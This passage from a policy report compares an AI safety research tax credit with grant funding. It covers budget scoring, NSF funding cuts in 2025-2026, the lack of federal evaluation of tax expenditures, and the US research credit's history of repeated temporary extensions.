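In 2025 the Senate instead used a "current policy" baseline, which assumes that tax cuts already in effect will continue, so extending them is counted as costing nothing. The Hill's *Senate budget blueprint empowers GOP chair* quotes Lindsey Graham, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, claiming authority under Section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act to choose the baseline. The Senate adopted the budget blueprint 51 to 48. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Parliamentarians Advise, Senators Decide* (2025) calls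 this a departure from past practice.

The estimated cost of the 2025 tax law depends heavily on the baseline. The ten-year scorecard for 2025 implies a total cost of about $4.4 trillion, nearly all of it from that law. In the same report, OMB says the law's true effect was to save $1.4 trillion, because the administration believes the baseline should include the extension of the 2017 tax cuts.

A new safety credit would still be scored at $1 billion under a current policy baseline, because it would not yet be in effect. But if the Senate used the same baseline when the credit came up for renewal, the extension would be scored as costing nothing, and senators would no longer need an offset.

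### Where a credit is more exposed

A credit faces more scrutiny than a grant when it is created. The grant programme appears as $100 million in one year's bill, often as a line in a committee report, whereas the credit has a published cost estimate of $1 billion. A grant programme also gets an estimate if Congress authorises it separately, but Congress can later fund it one year at a time.

The public score can be detailed. In June 2025 the Senate Finance Committee (2025) released preliminary JCT estimates for each provision and year in its part of the tax bill. Opponents could therefore see, before the Senate voted, that immediate deductions for domestic research would cost an estimated $141.5 billion over ten years. The annual cost would fall from $53.8 billion in 2025 to $2.4 billion in 2034, because most of it came from letting companies take deductions sooner.

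A large estimated cost also gives Congress a reason to shorten a tax break. The same table lists a deduction for tips at $30.8 billion, and the estimate is that low only because the deduction would end after 2028. ARI's ten-year sunset would reduce the estimated cost much less, since almost all of the credit's life would fall within the period that JCT scores.

Lawmakers can also use the score to see how much ending a credit would raise. The Finance Committee's draft cut back many of the clean energy credits that Congress had created or expanded in 2022. JCT estimated that limiting the clean electricity investment credit would raise $168.8 billion and ending the credit for buyers of new clean vehicles $78.4 billion. The final law also cut back both. These credits were in standing law, but that did not protect them when the majority wanted money for other tax cuts.

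Gleckman argues in *The Senate's Efforts To Make Corporate Tax Cuts Permanent May Prove Futile* that tax provisions Congress calls permanent often don't last. Congress created a permanent credit for business investment in 1962, suspended it in 1966, restored it in 1967, repealed it in 1969 and brought it back in 1971. A company planning a ten-year safety programme might have found a yearly appropriation about as reliable. But Congress had to act each time to change the credit, whereas a grant programme ends if Congress does nothing.

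### Research funding in 2025 and 2026

The yearly vote does not appear to be the main danger to grants at NSF, where Congress has recently prevented most losses. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked for $3.9 billion, a cut of 57%, but Congress voted $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before. NSF's main research account got $7,176.5 million, the same as in 2024. Two years of inflation made the loss larger in real terms.

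The President's officials did more damage in spring 2025, when NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants it had already awarded, many of them for research on diversity or misinformation. Congress had appropriated the money and had not rescinded it. Courts later ordered NSF to restore some of the grants.

Money also moved within NSF. Widder calculates that NSF's six traditional research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%, between 2024 and 2026. Its newer technology directorate gained $283 million, and most of the rest went to polar programmes, cross-cutting activities and support costs. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six did, including computer science, where NSF would probably place AI safety grants. A flat appropriation therefore does not protect a field of research from cuts.

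Widder (2026) concludes in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that NSF's standing in the executive branch collapsed while the appropriations committees kept defending the agency. Widder has long argued for more NSF funding, but the 2026 appropriations support this conclusion.

The same conflict continued in the 2027 budget. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reported in November that Senate appropriators, unlike those in the House, wanted a modest increase for NSF. The two chambers had not agreed by early December.

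Congress also tried to limit the administration's control over grants. Kovac, in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*, reported that the changes would have given appointed officials control of science funding. *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), an American Institute of Physics bulletin, noted that the block on OMB's new rule depended on the continuing resolution. This protection is weak because it will end with the resolution on 11 December unless Congress renews it.

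The federal body that tests AI models is even more exposed, because it is a small office within NIST. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. For fiscal 2024, the statement accompanying NIST's appropriation allowed up to $10 million for it, so NIST could spend less without defying Congress. The Commerce Department did not need a vote in Congress when, in June 2025, it renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mission that put more weight on US competitiveness.

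A safety credit would have avoided most of these problems. Officials don't choose which companies get it, so they could not have cancelled a thousand awards. But many of the researchers who lost NSF grants work at universities, which a credit against income tax would not have helped.

### Mandatory spending also escapes the yearly vote

A tax credit avoids the yearly vote because it is in standing law, but standing law can also fund a grant programme. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund, which pays for studies that compare medical treatments, gets mandatory money that does not depend on the yearly appropriation acts. Part of that money comes from a tax on health insurance. OMB lists $931 million for the fund in fiscal 2027, of which it will lose $53 million to sequestration. NSF also has $151 million of mandatory money for science education and will lose $9 million of it to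 sequestration.

Congress can also give mandatory money to agencies that normally rely on appropriations. The 2025 tax law included about $150 billion for defence and $130 billion for immigration enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law could have funded AI safety grants the same way, for one year or ten.

The table compares the three forms. It assumes that the mandatory programme has a fixed sum and is subject to sequestration, and that the credit has no cap.

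| | Appropriated grant | Mandatory grant | Tax credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a yearly vote | Yes | No | No |
| Has a fixed total | Yes | Yes | No |
| Competes under a subcommittee's total | Yes | No | No |
| Subject to the 5.7% cut | No | Yes | Only cash payments to companies |
| Baseline after expiry | Continues with inflation | Often continues | Ends |
| An agency chooses who is paid | Yes | Yes | No |

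The first and last rows show two different risks. Mandatory funding removes the risk that Congress will fail to renew a grant programme, but the agency that awards the money may still try to take it back. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the Environmental Protection Agency $27 billion for a fund to finance clean energy projects, with no need for yearly appropriations. In March 2025 the agency terminated $20 billion of grants it had already awarded, and the recipients sued.

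A company claiming a credit does not depend on an agency's choice in this way, because the statute entitles it to the money if it meets the conditions. The executive can still interpret those conditions strictly. In August 2025, for example, the Treasury made it harder for wind and solar developers to show that they had begun construction in time to qualify for tax credits. Which companies could claim a safety credit would depend largely on how the Treasury defined safety research.

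## Who checks whether a tax credit works?

If Congress enacted a safety credit, JCT and the Treasury would add it to their yearly lists of tax expenditures and, if it was large enough, estimate its cost. But no agency has a schedule for checking whether tax expenditures achieve their purpose.

The Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) estimates that the research credit will cost $188.9 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029, according to a February 2026 Congressional Research Service report. JCT's cost estimates can't show whether the credit works because they assume that companies would do the same research without it, and an evaluation has to test that assumption.

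Suppose companies spend $1 billion on safety research in the year before a 25% credit begins and $1.5 billion in the year after. If they would have spent $1.4 billion anyway, the credit has produced only $100 million of research. If the credit applies to all $1.5 billion, it costs the government $375 million.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, calls this kind of study an impact evaluation because it compares results with what would have happened without the programme. GAO's July 2026 overview, *Federal Programs*, also describes two less demanding kinds. For a safety credit, a process evaluation might check whether companies claimed only for qualifying work, and an outcome evaluation might check whether safety research grew.

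### GAO's recommendations since 1994

GAO has called for regular reviews of tax expenditures since June 1994. One option in its report that year was to review them together with spending programmes that serve the same purpose. Officials could then see whether a safety credit or NSF's safety grants had achieved more per dollar.

From fiscal 1998 to 2002, OMB's budget documents showed tax expenditures next to spending in the same policy area. In 1997 and 1999, OMB and the Treasury also outlined how they might evaluate tax expenditures, but they never set a schedule.

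GAO's *Government Performance and Accountability* (2005) repeated the 1994 recommendation. GAO asked OMB to consult the Treasury and decide which agencies would lead the reviews, when to carry them out and how to deal with poor data. OMB thought the idea had promise but said evaluation was the Treasury's responsibility because the Treasury had the data, while the Treasury deferred to OMB.

The GPRA Modernization Act of 2010 governs how federal agencies set goals and report results. It requires OMB to identify the tax expenditures that contribute to the government's cross-agency goals and to assess their contributions. It also requires a public inventory of all federal programmes. But the act does not require an evaluation of every tax expenditure, so a credit that supports none of these goals can go unassessed.

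OMB examined the 15 cross-agency goals set in 2014 and concluded that no tax expenditure was critical to any of them. GAO checked seven of the goals and agreed, according to its *Government Performance Management* (2025).

OMB also told agencies to identify tax expenditures that contributed to their own priority goals. In April 2013, GAO found that they had done so for one goal out of 102. OMB then extended the instruction to agencies' broader objectives and promised help from itself and the Treasury, but it dropped the promise in June 2015 because it lacked the capacity. GAO's *Tax Expenditures*, a 2016 review, found that 7 of the 24 largest agencies had identified 11 of the 169 tax expenditures between them. Those 11 accounted for $31.9 billion of the $1.23 trillion in revenue that the government gave up in 2015. GAO attributed the inaction partly to confusion about which agency was responsible.

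Agencies have set targets for spending programmes but not for tax credits with the same purpose. Accounting Today's *IRS Doesn't Have Enough Data to Assess Tax Expenditures* describes four such cases. In one, the Department of Energy aimed to cut petroleum use by 570 million gallons a year by 2011 through its vehicle technology programme. It had no target for a tax credit that also promoted fuel-efficient vehicles.

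In January 2025 OMB finally added 174 tax expenditures to the programme inventory, with estimates of their cost. But GAO's *Federal Programs* (2026), a March audit of the inventory, found no performance information or links to evaluations for any type of programme, including grants. OMB had told GAO a year earlier that it did not plan to develop the review framework.

The recommendation may also have become less of a priority for GAO. In *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), an August letter to OMB, GAO asks for action on fraud, improper payments and the inventory but does not mention tax expenditures.

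### What the public can see

Detailed public data on the research credit are out of date, even though the credit is old and large. The newest detailed IRS figures that the Congressional Research Service could find in February 2026 were from 2014. Companies claimed $12.6 billion that year, with manufacturers claiming 59% of it and the information sector 17%. The newest breakdown by company size is from 2013, when corporations with receipts of at least $250 million made 14% of the claims and received 85% of the money.

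The IRS has published some newer figures, including totals for individual lines of the claim form up to 2021, and the Congressional Research Service sees no reason to think the general pattern of claims has changed. That may be true of the split between corporations and other businesses, which still matches JCT's estimates, but it is a riskier assumption for AI. OpenAI began in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither can appear in the detailed data. JCT now expects the credit to cost about $38 billion a year, three times what companies claimed in 2014.

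Even up-to-date statistics would leave out most of what a grant record contains. For each award, NSF publishes the researcher's name, the institution, the amount, the dates and a project summary. Anyone can use these records to list NSF's AI safety grants, check whether a few laboratories receive most of the money and look for the resulting papers.

Federal law keeps tax returns confidential, so nobody outside the government can make a similar list of research credit claims. Listed companies often report how much the credit reduced their tax, but they don't have to say which projects earned it. Confidentiality helps protect companies, since a list of projects could show competitors what they were developing. The law also bars the IRS from publishing statistics that would identify a taxpayer. If four or five developers claimed most of a safety credit, the IRS might have to withhold figures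 that it could safely publish for a credit with thousands of claimants.

### What officials can see

Government researchers with access to tax returns can learn much more. Members of JCT's staff followed corporations' research deductions and credits from 2012 to 2016 (Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States*). The average company earned 41 cents of tax benefits for each dollar it spent on research, but companies often had to wait to use them, which reduced their value to 36 cents. For young, small companies making a loss, the benefits were worth 23 cents.

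Most of the delay in using these tax breaks came from the credit. Companies used 97% of the value of their research deductions in the year they claimed them, but only about 56% of the value of their credits. One reason is that a company must use up losses and credits from earlier years before it can use new credits.

Pecoraro and colleagues illustrate this with two companies that each earn a $1.50 credit in a year when they lose $25. The next year, both have $50 of income before they deduct past losses. The first company has $10 of losses and $2 of credits from earlier years. After deducting all its losses, it still owes enough tax to use both the old credits and the new one. The second company has $60 of older losses, which reduce its taxable income to zero, so it can't use the new credit yet.

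These findings bear on the suggestion that a safety credit could be refundable. Refunds would improve the incentive most for young, small companies. But larger companies with losses hold most of the credits that go unused in the first year, so they could receive most of the money spent on a general refund. Outsiders could not have calculated this from the published totals. The study measures what companies received but does not estimate how much research they did because of it.

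### How much research does the credit produce?

The research credit's headline rates are 20% and 14%, but the Congressional Research Service estimates it is worth an average of 8.2 cents per extra dollar of research.

Under the regular credit, the minimum base reduces the rate to 10% for nearly all companies. Under the simplified credit, an extra dollar of research earns 14 cents now but raises the base for the next three years, which reduces the credit by about 2.3 cents each year. At the 6.82% interest rate that the Congressional Research Service uses, those losses are worth about 6.1 cents today, leaving a gain of 7.9 cents. The 8.2% average weights the two versions by how much research companies claim under each, and accounts for a rule that usually counts only 65% of payments to contractors.

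Congress wanted the credit to reward additional research, so the base was supposed to exclude what a company would have done anyway. The minimum base undermines this purpose because it is half of current spending and so rises whenever the company spends more. At a 20% credit rate, a company subject to the minimum base gets $10 million if it spends $100 million and $11 million if it spends $110 million. The government pays $11 million to provide a $1 million incentive. A 20% credit on only the spending above $100 million would provide a $2 million incentive and cost $2 million.

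The Congressional Research Service concludes that the credit targets additional research no better than a flat credit would. A flat rate of about 8.2% on all qualifying research would cost roughly the same and provide the same incentive, with much less paperwork.

To estimate the credit's effect on research, the Congressional Research Service first calculates what it costs a company to hold a dollar's worth of research for a year. It assumes that research loses 17.45% of its value each year as it becomes outdated. Investors also require a return of about 6.8%. With expensing but no credit, the yearly cost is therefore 24.23 cents. The credit reduces it by 8.6%, to 22.15 cents.

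The result then depends on the elasticity, the percentage by which research rises when its cost falls by 1%. Older studies estimate it at about 1, and more recent ones at 2 to 4. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the 8.2% rate, before any reduction in the company's deduction.

| Assumed elasticity | Increase in research | Extra research per dollar of credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | $0.97 |
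| 2 | 17.2% | $1.79 |
| 4 | 34.3% | $3.11 |

At the low end, the credit does no better than if the government had paid for the extra research itself, while at the high end it is a bargain. The Congressional Research Service did not measure companies' response to today's credit, so its range is only as reliable as the earlier studies it draws on. One of them, by Nirupama Rao, examines the credit's first decade. Another is by Russell Thomson, who finds an elasticity of about 4 in the long run but only 0.5 in the short run, and warns that the long-run figure is less certain. With an elasticity of 0.5, the credit would increase research by only 4.3%.

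Some of the extra spending may also go to higher pay for the same work. Wages made up 70% of qualifying costs in 2014, and the Congressional Research Service warns that a company could use the credit to pay its existing researchers more. This could be a particular problem for a safety credit, because companies would be bidding for the few people with the necessary experience. Spending on safety research might then rise by 20% while the number of researchers hardly changed.

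### More research of what kind?

An estimate that research rose by 8.6% or 34.3% does not measure the value of the extra projects. Companies choose which projects to pursue under the credit, and $10 million spent on making a chatbot more entertaining adds as much to the total as $10 million spent on detecting deception by AI systems.

The Congressional Research Service considers the average value of research to society. Most of the studies it cites put the total return at two to four times the company's own return. If the ratio is two, companies should keep investing until their own return has fallen from about 6.8% to 3.4%. Adding the 17.45% yearly loss in value gives a yearly cost of about 20.8 cents per dollar invested. That is 14% less than the 24.23 cents at a 6.8% return, so the ideal credit would be 14%. If the ratio is four, the same calculation gives 21%. Both are well above the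 current credit of 8.2%.

That is a reasonable argument for a larger research credit, but weak evidence for a safety credit. The calculation uses an average across many kinds of research, and the Congressional Research Service finds little evidence about which industries or investments deserve more support. If most of the benefit of safety research goes to other people, its ratio could be well above four, which would justify a higher rate. But someone would have to show this for the projects companies actually claimed. The average also includes research that harms others, for example because rivals may spend too much in a race to be first.

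Evaluating a safety credit would therefore require both people who understand the research and people with access to the tax returns. The Treasury has the returns, but much of the government's technical expertise is at NIST and NSF, which normally can't see them.

### Canada's evaluations

Canada publishes some evaluations alongside its cost estimates. The Government of Canada's *Report on Federal Tax Expenditures* (2026) has a section for evaluations and research papers and a framework for evaluating tax expenditures. The government's *Federal tax expenditures* page lists two studies for 2026, an evaluation of the Canada Child Benefit and an analysis of how the tax system affects different groups. An older list, on the government's *Taxes and tariffs* page, includes a 1998 report on the tax incentives for scientific research and experimental development.

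The Government of Canada evaluates only a small share of its tax expenditures each year. The data for its *Report on Federal Tax Expenditures* (2025) cover 395 tax measures, and its *Report on Federal Tax Expenditures 2023* (2023) contains three studies. At that rate, studying every measure once would take more than 130 years, though many are probably too minor to need a study. Two of the three studies in 2023 were profiles, one of a deduction for people in northern Canada and one of the tuition credit. A profile can show who claims a tax break without showing whether it changed anyone's behaviour.

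Canada's system is still better than the American one in an important respect, because its government has a regular place to publish evaluations and a published method for doing them. A study does not depend on OMB and the Treasury agreeing whose job it is. But an unfavorable evaluation does not automatically end a tax break.

### State evaluation laws

Many US states have gone further and made evaluation compulsory. Rodriguez and Tortarolo (2025), in *Tax Expenditure and Transparency Laws in the U.S.*, count 23 state legislatures that have passed such laws since 2012. The laws generally cover tax incentives above a certain cost. A state agency must compare each incentive's costs with its benefits and consider whether direct spending would work better, typically every three to five years or when the incentive is about to expire. Legislators then hold hearings on the results.

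Rodriguez and Tortarolo collected the states' official tax expenditure reports and compared the totals before and after each law, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. After a state passed a law, its reported tax expenditures rose by an average of 14%, or about $2.4 billion. Pooling the years before and after gives a second estimate of 12%.

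Tax revenue and direct spending did not change, however. If the states had really given away 14% more in tax breaks, they should have collected less tax. The paper therefore concludes that the states had already been giving up this revenue and had only begun to report it. The paper is preliminary, but the explanation is plausible, because an agency that must evaluate an incentive first has to find out what it costs.

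There is less evidence that the laws changed policy. If legislatures had used the evaluations to end many expensive incentives, revenue should have risen, but it did not. Legislatures may have improved or repealed a few small incentives without visibly changing total revenue. Voters do not seem to have reacted either, since the governing party's share of the vote stayed about the same.

### Are grants evaluated any better?

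Congress votes on grant money every year, but it can do so without knowing whether the grants work. NSF's 3% cut in 2026, for example, does not show that its research had become less valuable.

According to GAO's July overview, many federal programmes lack clear goals or the data to measure results. Agencies often record how much they spent or how many people they served, but not whether anyone's life improved. In a 2020 survey, only about a third of federal managers said they had access to evaluations that could help them run their programmes. Managers of an AI safety programme could similarly count grants and papers without checking whether any developer had used the results.

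NSF's expert reviews don't fill this gap, because reviewers judge how promising a project looks before it begins. The Congressional Research Service also cites evidence that government research outside defence brings higher returns to society than private research. That supports public research in general but does not show that any particular grant programme works.

Grants are easier to evaluate in one way, because an agency knows who applied and failed. NSF could compare researchers who narrowly won a safety grant with those who narrowly missed one, and see which group produced more useful work. A tax credit has no rejected applicants, so evaluators might compare companies just above and below a size limit, or the same companies before and after a change in the rate. Neither comparison would work well for a safety credit if a few very large developers did most of the research.

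A grant programme also belongs to an agency that can act on criticism. In 2019 GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security was not properly tracking how cities used money from a programme to detect nuclear terrorism. By 2024 the department had set goals and performance measures and was reviewing the programme's finances every quarter. Individual agencies have carried out 51 of GAO's 53 recommendations to them about the 2010 performance law.

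## What does the research credit's history of extensions show?

A sunset is supposed to make Congress review a tax break before renewing it. The research credit reached an end date seventeen times between 1985 and 2014, and Congress renewed it every time, usually late. The first sixteen renewals were temporary, and the last, in December 2015, made the credit permanent.

### The original credit

Congress created the research credit in the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981. Business research had been shrinking as a share of the economy since the late 1960s, and many analysts thought the decline helped explain slow productivity growth and the troubles of some US industries. The credit took effect on 1 July 1981 and was due to end on 31 December 1985.

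The research credit's rate was 25%, the same as in ARI's proposal for a safety credit. The Congressional Research Service's *Research Tax Credit* (2016) found no evidence that Congress had based this figure on a careful study of how much research benefits society or how companies respond to its cost.

The credit covered only spending above a base, which was the company's average over the previous three years or half of its current spending, whichever was higher. The average applied unless the company's current spending was more than double that average. The incentive was then far weaker than 25%, because extra research raised the base in later years. A company that spent an extra $1 million on research received $250,000 of credit that year, but if its spending kept growing, it lost about $83,000 of credit in each of the next three years. Its only gain was the use of the money in the meantime,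 worth about $23,000 at 5% interest. A safety credit for only the increase over last year's spending would also be weakened because extra research would raise the later base.

### Thirteen lapses

The table lists the sixteen temporary extensions and the permanent one. The credit lapsed whenever the President signed the renewal after the credit's end date.

| | Due to end | Renewal signed | Gap filled retroactively? | Main change to the credit |
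|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 Dec 1985 | 22 Oct 1986 | Yes | Rate cut from 25% to 20% |
| 2 | 31 Dec 1988 | 10 Nov 1988 | No gap | Research deduction reduced by half the credit |
| 3 | 31 Dec 1989 | 19 Dec 1989 | No gap | New base; deduction reduced by the whole credit |
| 4 | 31 Dec 1990 | 5 Nov 1990 | No gap | Minor |
| 5 | 31 Dec 1991 | 11 Dec 1991 | No gap | None |
| 6 | 30 Jun 1992 | 10 Aug 1993 | Yes | New base for start-ups |
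| 7 | 30 Jun 1995 | 20 Aug 1996 | Only from 1 Jul 1996 | Alternative formula added |
| 8 | 31 May 1997 | 5 Aug 1997 | Yes | None |
| 9 | 30 Jun 1998 | 21 Oct 1998 | Yes | None |
| 10 | 30 Jun 1999 | 17 Dec 1999 | Yes | Higher rates in the alternative formula |
| 11 | 30 Jun 2004 | 4 Oct 2004 | Yes | None |
| 12 | 31 Dec 2005 | 20 Dec 2006 | Yes | Simplified credit added |
| 13 | 31 Dec 2007 | 3 Oct 2008 | Yes | Simplified credit raised from 12% to 14% |
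| 14 | 31 Dec 2009 | 17 Dec 2010 | Yes | None |
| 15 | 31 Dec 2011 | 2 Jan 2013 | Yes | Minor |
| 16 | 31 Dec 2013 | 19 Dec 2014 | Yes | None |
| Permanent | 31 Dec 2014 | 18 Dec 2015 | Yes | Small companies can use it against payroll tax |

Published counts differ. The Tax Foundation, for example, writes that the credit expired and was extended 16 times. The table shows thirteen lapses. Congress renewed the credit on time four times in a row, from 1988 to 1991, and late every other time, including when it made the credit permanent.

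The credit had lapsed for almost ten of the 34 years between its creation and the permanent extension, and the lapses became longer towards the end. Between January 2006 and December 2015, companies had no credit in current law more than half of the time. In an extreme case, President Obama signed the 2014 renewal on 19 December and it ran only to 31 December, so it covered twelve days of future research and almost a year of research that companies had already done.

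Congress renewed the credit retroactively after every lapse except the one that began in July 1995. The 1996 act restored it only from 1 July 1996, so research done in the twelve months before that date never qualified. A company at the minimum base that spent $100 million on research during those months lost a $10 million credit. At the 35% corporate tax rate of the time, that credit would have been worth $6.5 million after the reduction in the company's research deduction.

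### Why the credit stayed temporary

The credit's official cost was the main obstacle to making it permanent. Guenther (2015), in *Research Tax Credit*, describes a cycle that had repeated since the mid-1990s. Whenever the credit was about to expire, its supporters in Congress and business called for a permanent extension, and the President endorsed one. Congressional leaders then negotiated over a tax bill that might include a permanent extension, but they could not reconcile the cost with their other priorities and agreed on a short extension instead.

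A short extension looked much cheaper than a permanent one because estimators assumed that the credit would end on schedule. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, put the cost of the two-year extension signed in January 2013 at $14.3 billion. The permanent extension of 2015 had an estimated ten-year cost of $113.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions that Expired in 2014 (“Tax Extenders”)*. When Congress insisted on offsets, supporters of a two-year extension had to find only the smaller sum. The Tax Policy Center notes that some tax breaks are temporary because their backers want them to be permanent but can't find the money for more than a few years.

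In 1990 and 1991, budget rules already required Congress to count the cost of a long extension over ten years and offset it with tax increases or spending cuts. The Tax Extension Act of 1991 renewed the research credit for just six months. The longest temporary extension, signed in 1999, lasted five years, half the period that ARI proposes for a safety credit.

Congress also usually renewed the research credit together with dozens of other temporary provisions, known as tax extenders. The 2015 package dealt with 52 provisions that had expired at the end of 2014, including tax breaks for racehorses, motorsport tracks, film production and teachers who buy classroom supplies. The Economic Policy Institute argues that combining provisions gives almost every legislator and lobbyist a reason to support the package, so provisions that could not win a majority on their own become law. It counts 42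 temporary provisions in the tax code in 1998 and 79 in early 2014.

The research credit was the largest extender and had support in both parties, so it helped the others pass. But bundling it with other measures could also delay it. In 1992 Congress passed two bills that would have extended the credit, and President George H. W. Bush vetoed both for reasons unrelated to research. Companies then waited until August 1993 for an extension. In summer 2006 Republican leaders attached a two-year extension to a bill that would have cut the estate tax and raised the minimum wage, hoping the credit's popularity would attract votes. The bill failed in the Senate, and the credit remained expired until December.

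Congress made the research credit permanent through a package too. In 2015 the House passed a separate bill to do this, but it did not become law. The act that succeeded, the Protecting Americans from Tax Hikes Act, was part of a large spending bill. It also made several business tax breaks permanent, along with larger credits for low-income workers, families with children and college students, so both parties could claim a victory.

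The packages continued without the research credit. In the opinion article *Failure to Govern*, Michel (2020), a former analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, reported that lobbyists were working to revive about three dozen expiring subsidies that December. According to Michel, a popular tax cut for small producers of beer, wine and spirits was now helping the less popular provisions pass.

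### What did the renewals change?

In principle, an expiry date gives Congress a chance to weigh a tax break's costs and benefits. The economist Rosanne Altshuler told the Senate Finance Committee in 2012 that this reasoning had been "an absolute failure in practice", because Congress renewed expiring tax breaks as a package without systematic review.

The research credit's record is somewhat better. Six of the sixteen extensions made no notable change to it, but several others redesigned it. The first extension, in the Tax Reform Act of 1986, reduced the rate from 25% to 20%, changed the definition of qualifying research, and added a separate credit for payments to universities and similar organisations for basic research. Congress was lowering tax rates in general and taxing different investments more evenly, and the credit was one of many provisions it cut back. The Congressional Research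 Service doesn't attribute the rate cut to an evaluation of the credit's first five years.

The 1989 renewal is a better example of a useful correction. Congress replaced the three-year average after critics pointed out its flaw. For an established company, the new base depended on its ratio of research to sales between 1984 and 1988. A company with a ratio of 4% and average sales of $1.5 billion over the previous four years would have had a base of $60 million, so $100 million of research would have earned a 20% credit on $40 million, or $8 million. Another $1 million of research would have earned $200,000 without raising the base in later years.

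Some companies benefited less from this change, many of them because the minimum base halved their rate on extra research. The new formula also tied established companies' credits to their circumstances in the 1980s, so a company whose sales had since grown much faster than its research could get no credit, however much it spent. Guenther cites a study by the economist William Cox, which estimated that 22% of the 900 listed US companies with the largest research budgets in 1994 could not have claimed the regular credit that year.

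Congress added an alternative formula in 1996 and, in the 2006 renewal, the simplified credit that many companies use today. By 2010 the simplified credit accounted for 67% of qualifying research. Its base depends on the previous three years' spending, as it did in the design Congress abandoned in 1989, but spending now has only half as strong an effect on future credits.

Some evidence suggests that the credit worked better after its first few years. Laura Tyson and Greg Linden reviewed 11 studies in 2012, and the Congressional Research Service summarises their results. For 1981 to 1985, estimates of extra research per dollar of credit were well below $1. For various periods between 1985 and 1997, they ranged from $0.95 to $2.96. Better design may explain part of the increase, but some of the later periods began before Congress changed the base, and the studies used different methods and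 data.

Companies and the IRS disagreed about which research qualified for the credit throughout its sixteen temporary extensions and afterward. The IRS did not issue final regulations clarifying the definition until December 2003, and the disputes continued after that. According to GAO figures cited by Guenther, in each year from 2000 to 2003 IRS examiners recommended changes that would have reduced the credits of corporations with receipts of at least $1 billion by between 16.5% and 27.1%. A definition of AI safety research would probably cause at least as many disputes, and an expiry date would not resolve them.

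Congress also changed the credit without being prompted by an expiry date. In 2005, it added a credit for payments to energy research groups as part of an energy law. In July 2008, while the research credit was expired, it let corporations give up certain faster deductions for equipment in exchange for cash for their old, unused research and minimum tax credits, up to $30 million each. After the credit became permanent, Congress raised the amount that start-ups can use against payroll tax from $250,000 to $500,000 a year. The sunsets gave Congress regular occasions to revise the credit, but it might have made some of the same revisions without them.

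### Lobbying and donations

Some scholars think legislators kept tax breaks temporary because they benefited from the renewals. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar 2011) argues that each approaching sunset gives members of Congress another chance to collect campaign donations and other favours from the companies that want an extension. Legislators could also threaten to repeal a permanent credit, but companies have less reason to fear this because repeal requires a vote in both chambers and the President's signature, whereas a temporary credit ends if Congress does nothing.

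Limits on campaign donations could strengthen this effect. If a company can give a legislator only a limited amount per election, the legislator can collect more by extending a temporary law over several elections than by passing a permanent one. Viswanathan (2007) similarly argues in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code* that uncertainty about expiring tax provisions gives legislators opportunities to extract benefits from lobbyists.

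Kysar's evidence is mostly anecdotal. In 1995 an unnamed lobbyist told the journal *Tax Notes* that temporary provisions guaranteed a client who would help pay the lobbyist's mortgage. The lobbyist would promise to fight for a permanent extension, warn that even six months would be lucky, and then win a year and look like a hero. In a 2010 article in the same journal, a member of Congress told a staff member why the extenders were not permanent: "I'd lose all my friends!" Kysar also cites a letter in which Senate Republicans asked President Obama to extend and improve the research credit instead of making it permanent, as he had proposed in his 2011 budget.

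The two quotations suggest that some people in Washington understood how renewals could benefit them, but not that this is why the research credit stayed temporary. The senators may have written their letter for other reasons, such as the cost of permanence or a wish for a higher rate. More convincing evidence would be that companies with large research budgets gave more to members of the tax committees before each expiry and less after 2015.

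George Yin, another legal scholar, doubts that legislators need sunsets to attract donations, because companies always want something else from Congress, so a legislator who made the research credit permanent could ask for support on the next bill. Kysar replies that each legislator has only a few interest groups that care enough to give large sums, so losing one recurring issue would matter.

Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, also objects that many temporary laws expire or become permanent, both of which legislators who profited from renewals would have reason to prevent. Congress made the research credit permanent in 2015, for example, giving up any income from its renewals. Eyal-Cohen thinks temporary laws often last because each renewal makes the next more likely. Companies, trade associations and agencies adapt to the law and then have more reason to defend it.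 Repeated extension also makes the existing policy seem normal and alternatives harder to adopt. A temporary credit can therefore become permanent without anyone planning it.

Budget rules explain the short extensions better than donations do, because they account for the timing of specific decisions, such as the six-month extension in 1991. But the two explanations could both be true. A legislator who could not find the money for a permanent credit might still have welcomed donations from lobbyists seeking another extension two years later.

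### Did uncertainty discourage research?

Many research projects take longer than a year or two. Guenther argues that if managers can't rely on the credit for the life of a project, they may ignore it when they set their research budgets. The credit would then cost the government money without producing much research. This problem is probably worse for drug companies, whose projects are long and need expensive facilities, than for software companies. In AI safety research, a company can test a new model for dangerous abilities in weeks, but developing ways to control much more capable systems may take years.

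In *Nothing is Certain Except Death and Taxes* (2024), Chang, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, tested whether people had been uncertain about the renewals. The study covers the ten renewals from 1997 to 2015, including the permanent one, and looks at share prices around the days when members of Congress introduced each bill and when the President signed it. If investors had not expected a renewal at all, shares in companies that claimed the credit should have risen by about 0.8% on average, because their prices would not yet have included the value of the renewed credit.

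Chang found no statistically significant average rise in share prices around the renewals, and the estimates imply that investors had put the chance of an extension above 95%. The result was similar for the tenth of companies with the largest credits relative to their assets, whose shares should have risen by about 8% if an extension had been a complete surprise. The October 1998 renewal was an exception. Share prices around its signing suggest that investors had thought it only about 70% likely.

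The signing dates are a weak test, because both chambers have already passed the bill by then. Investors may also learn little from a bill's introduction about whether it will pass, and much of the important news comes between the two dates. Chang therefore also searched about eight million news items from 1998 onwards. Of the 31 that directly assessed whether at least one chamber would extend the credit, 30 described an extension as likely. In a broader set of 237 items, 93% were positive, but this set counts as positive any organisation that urged Congress to renew the credit, which a company might do because it is worried.

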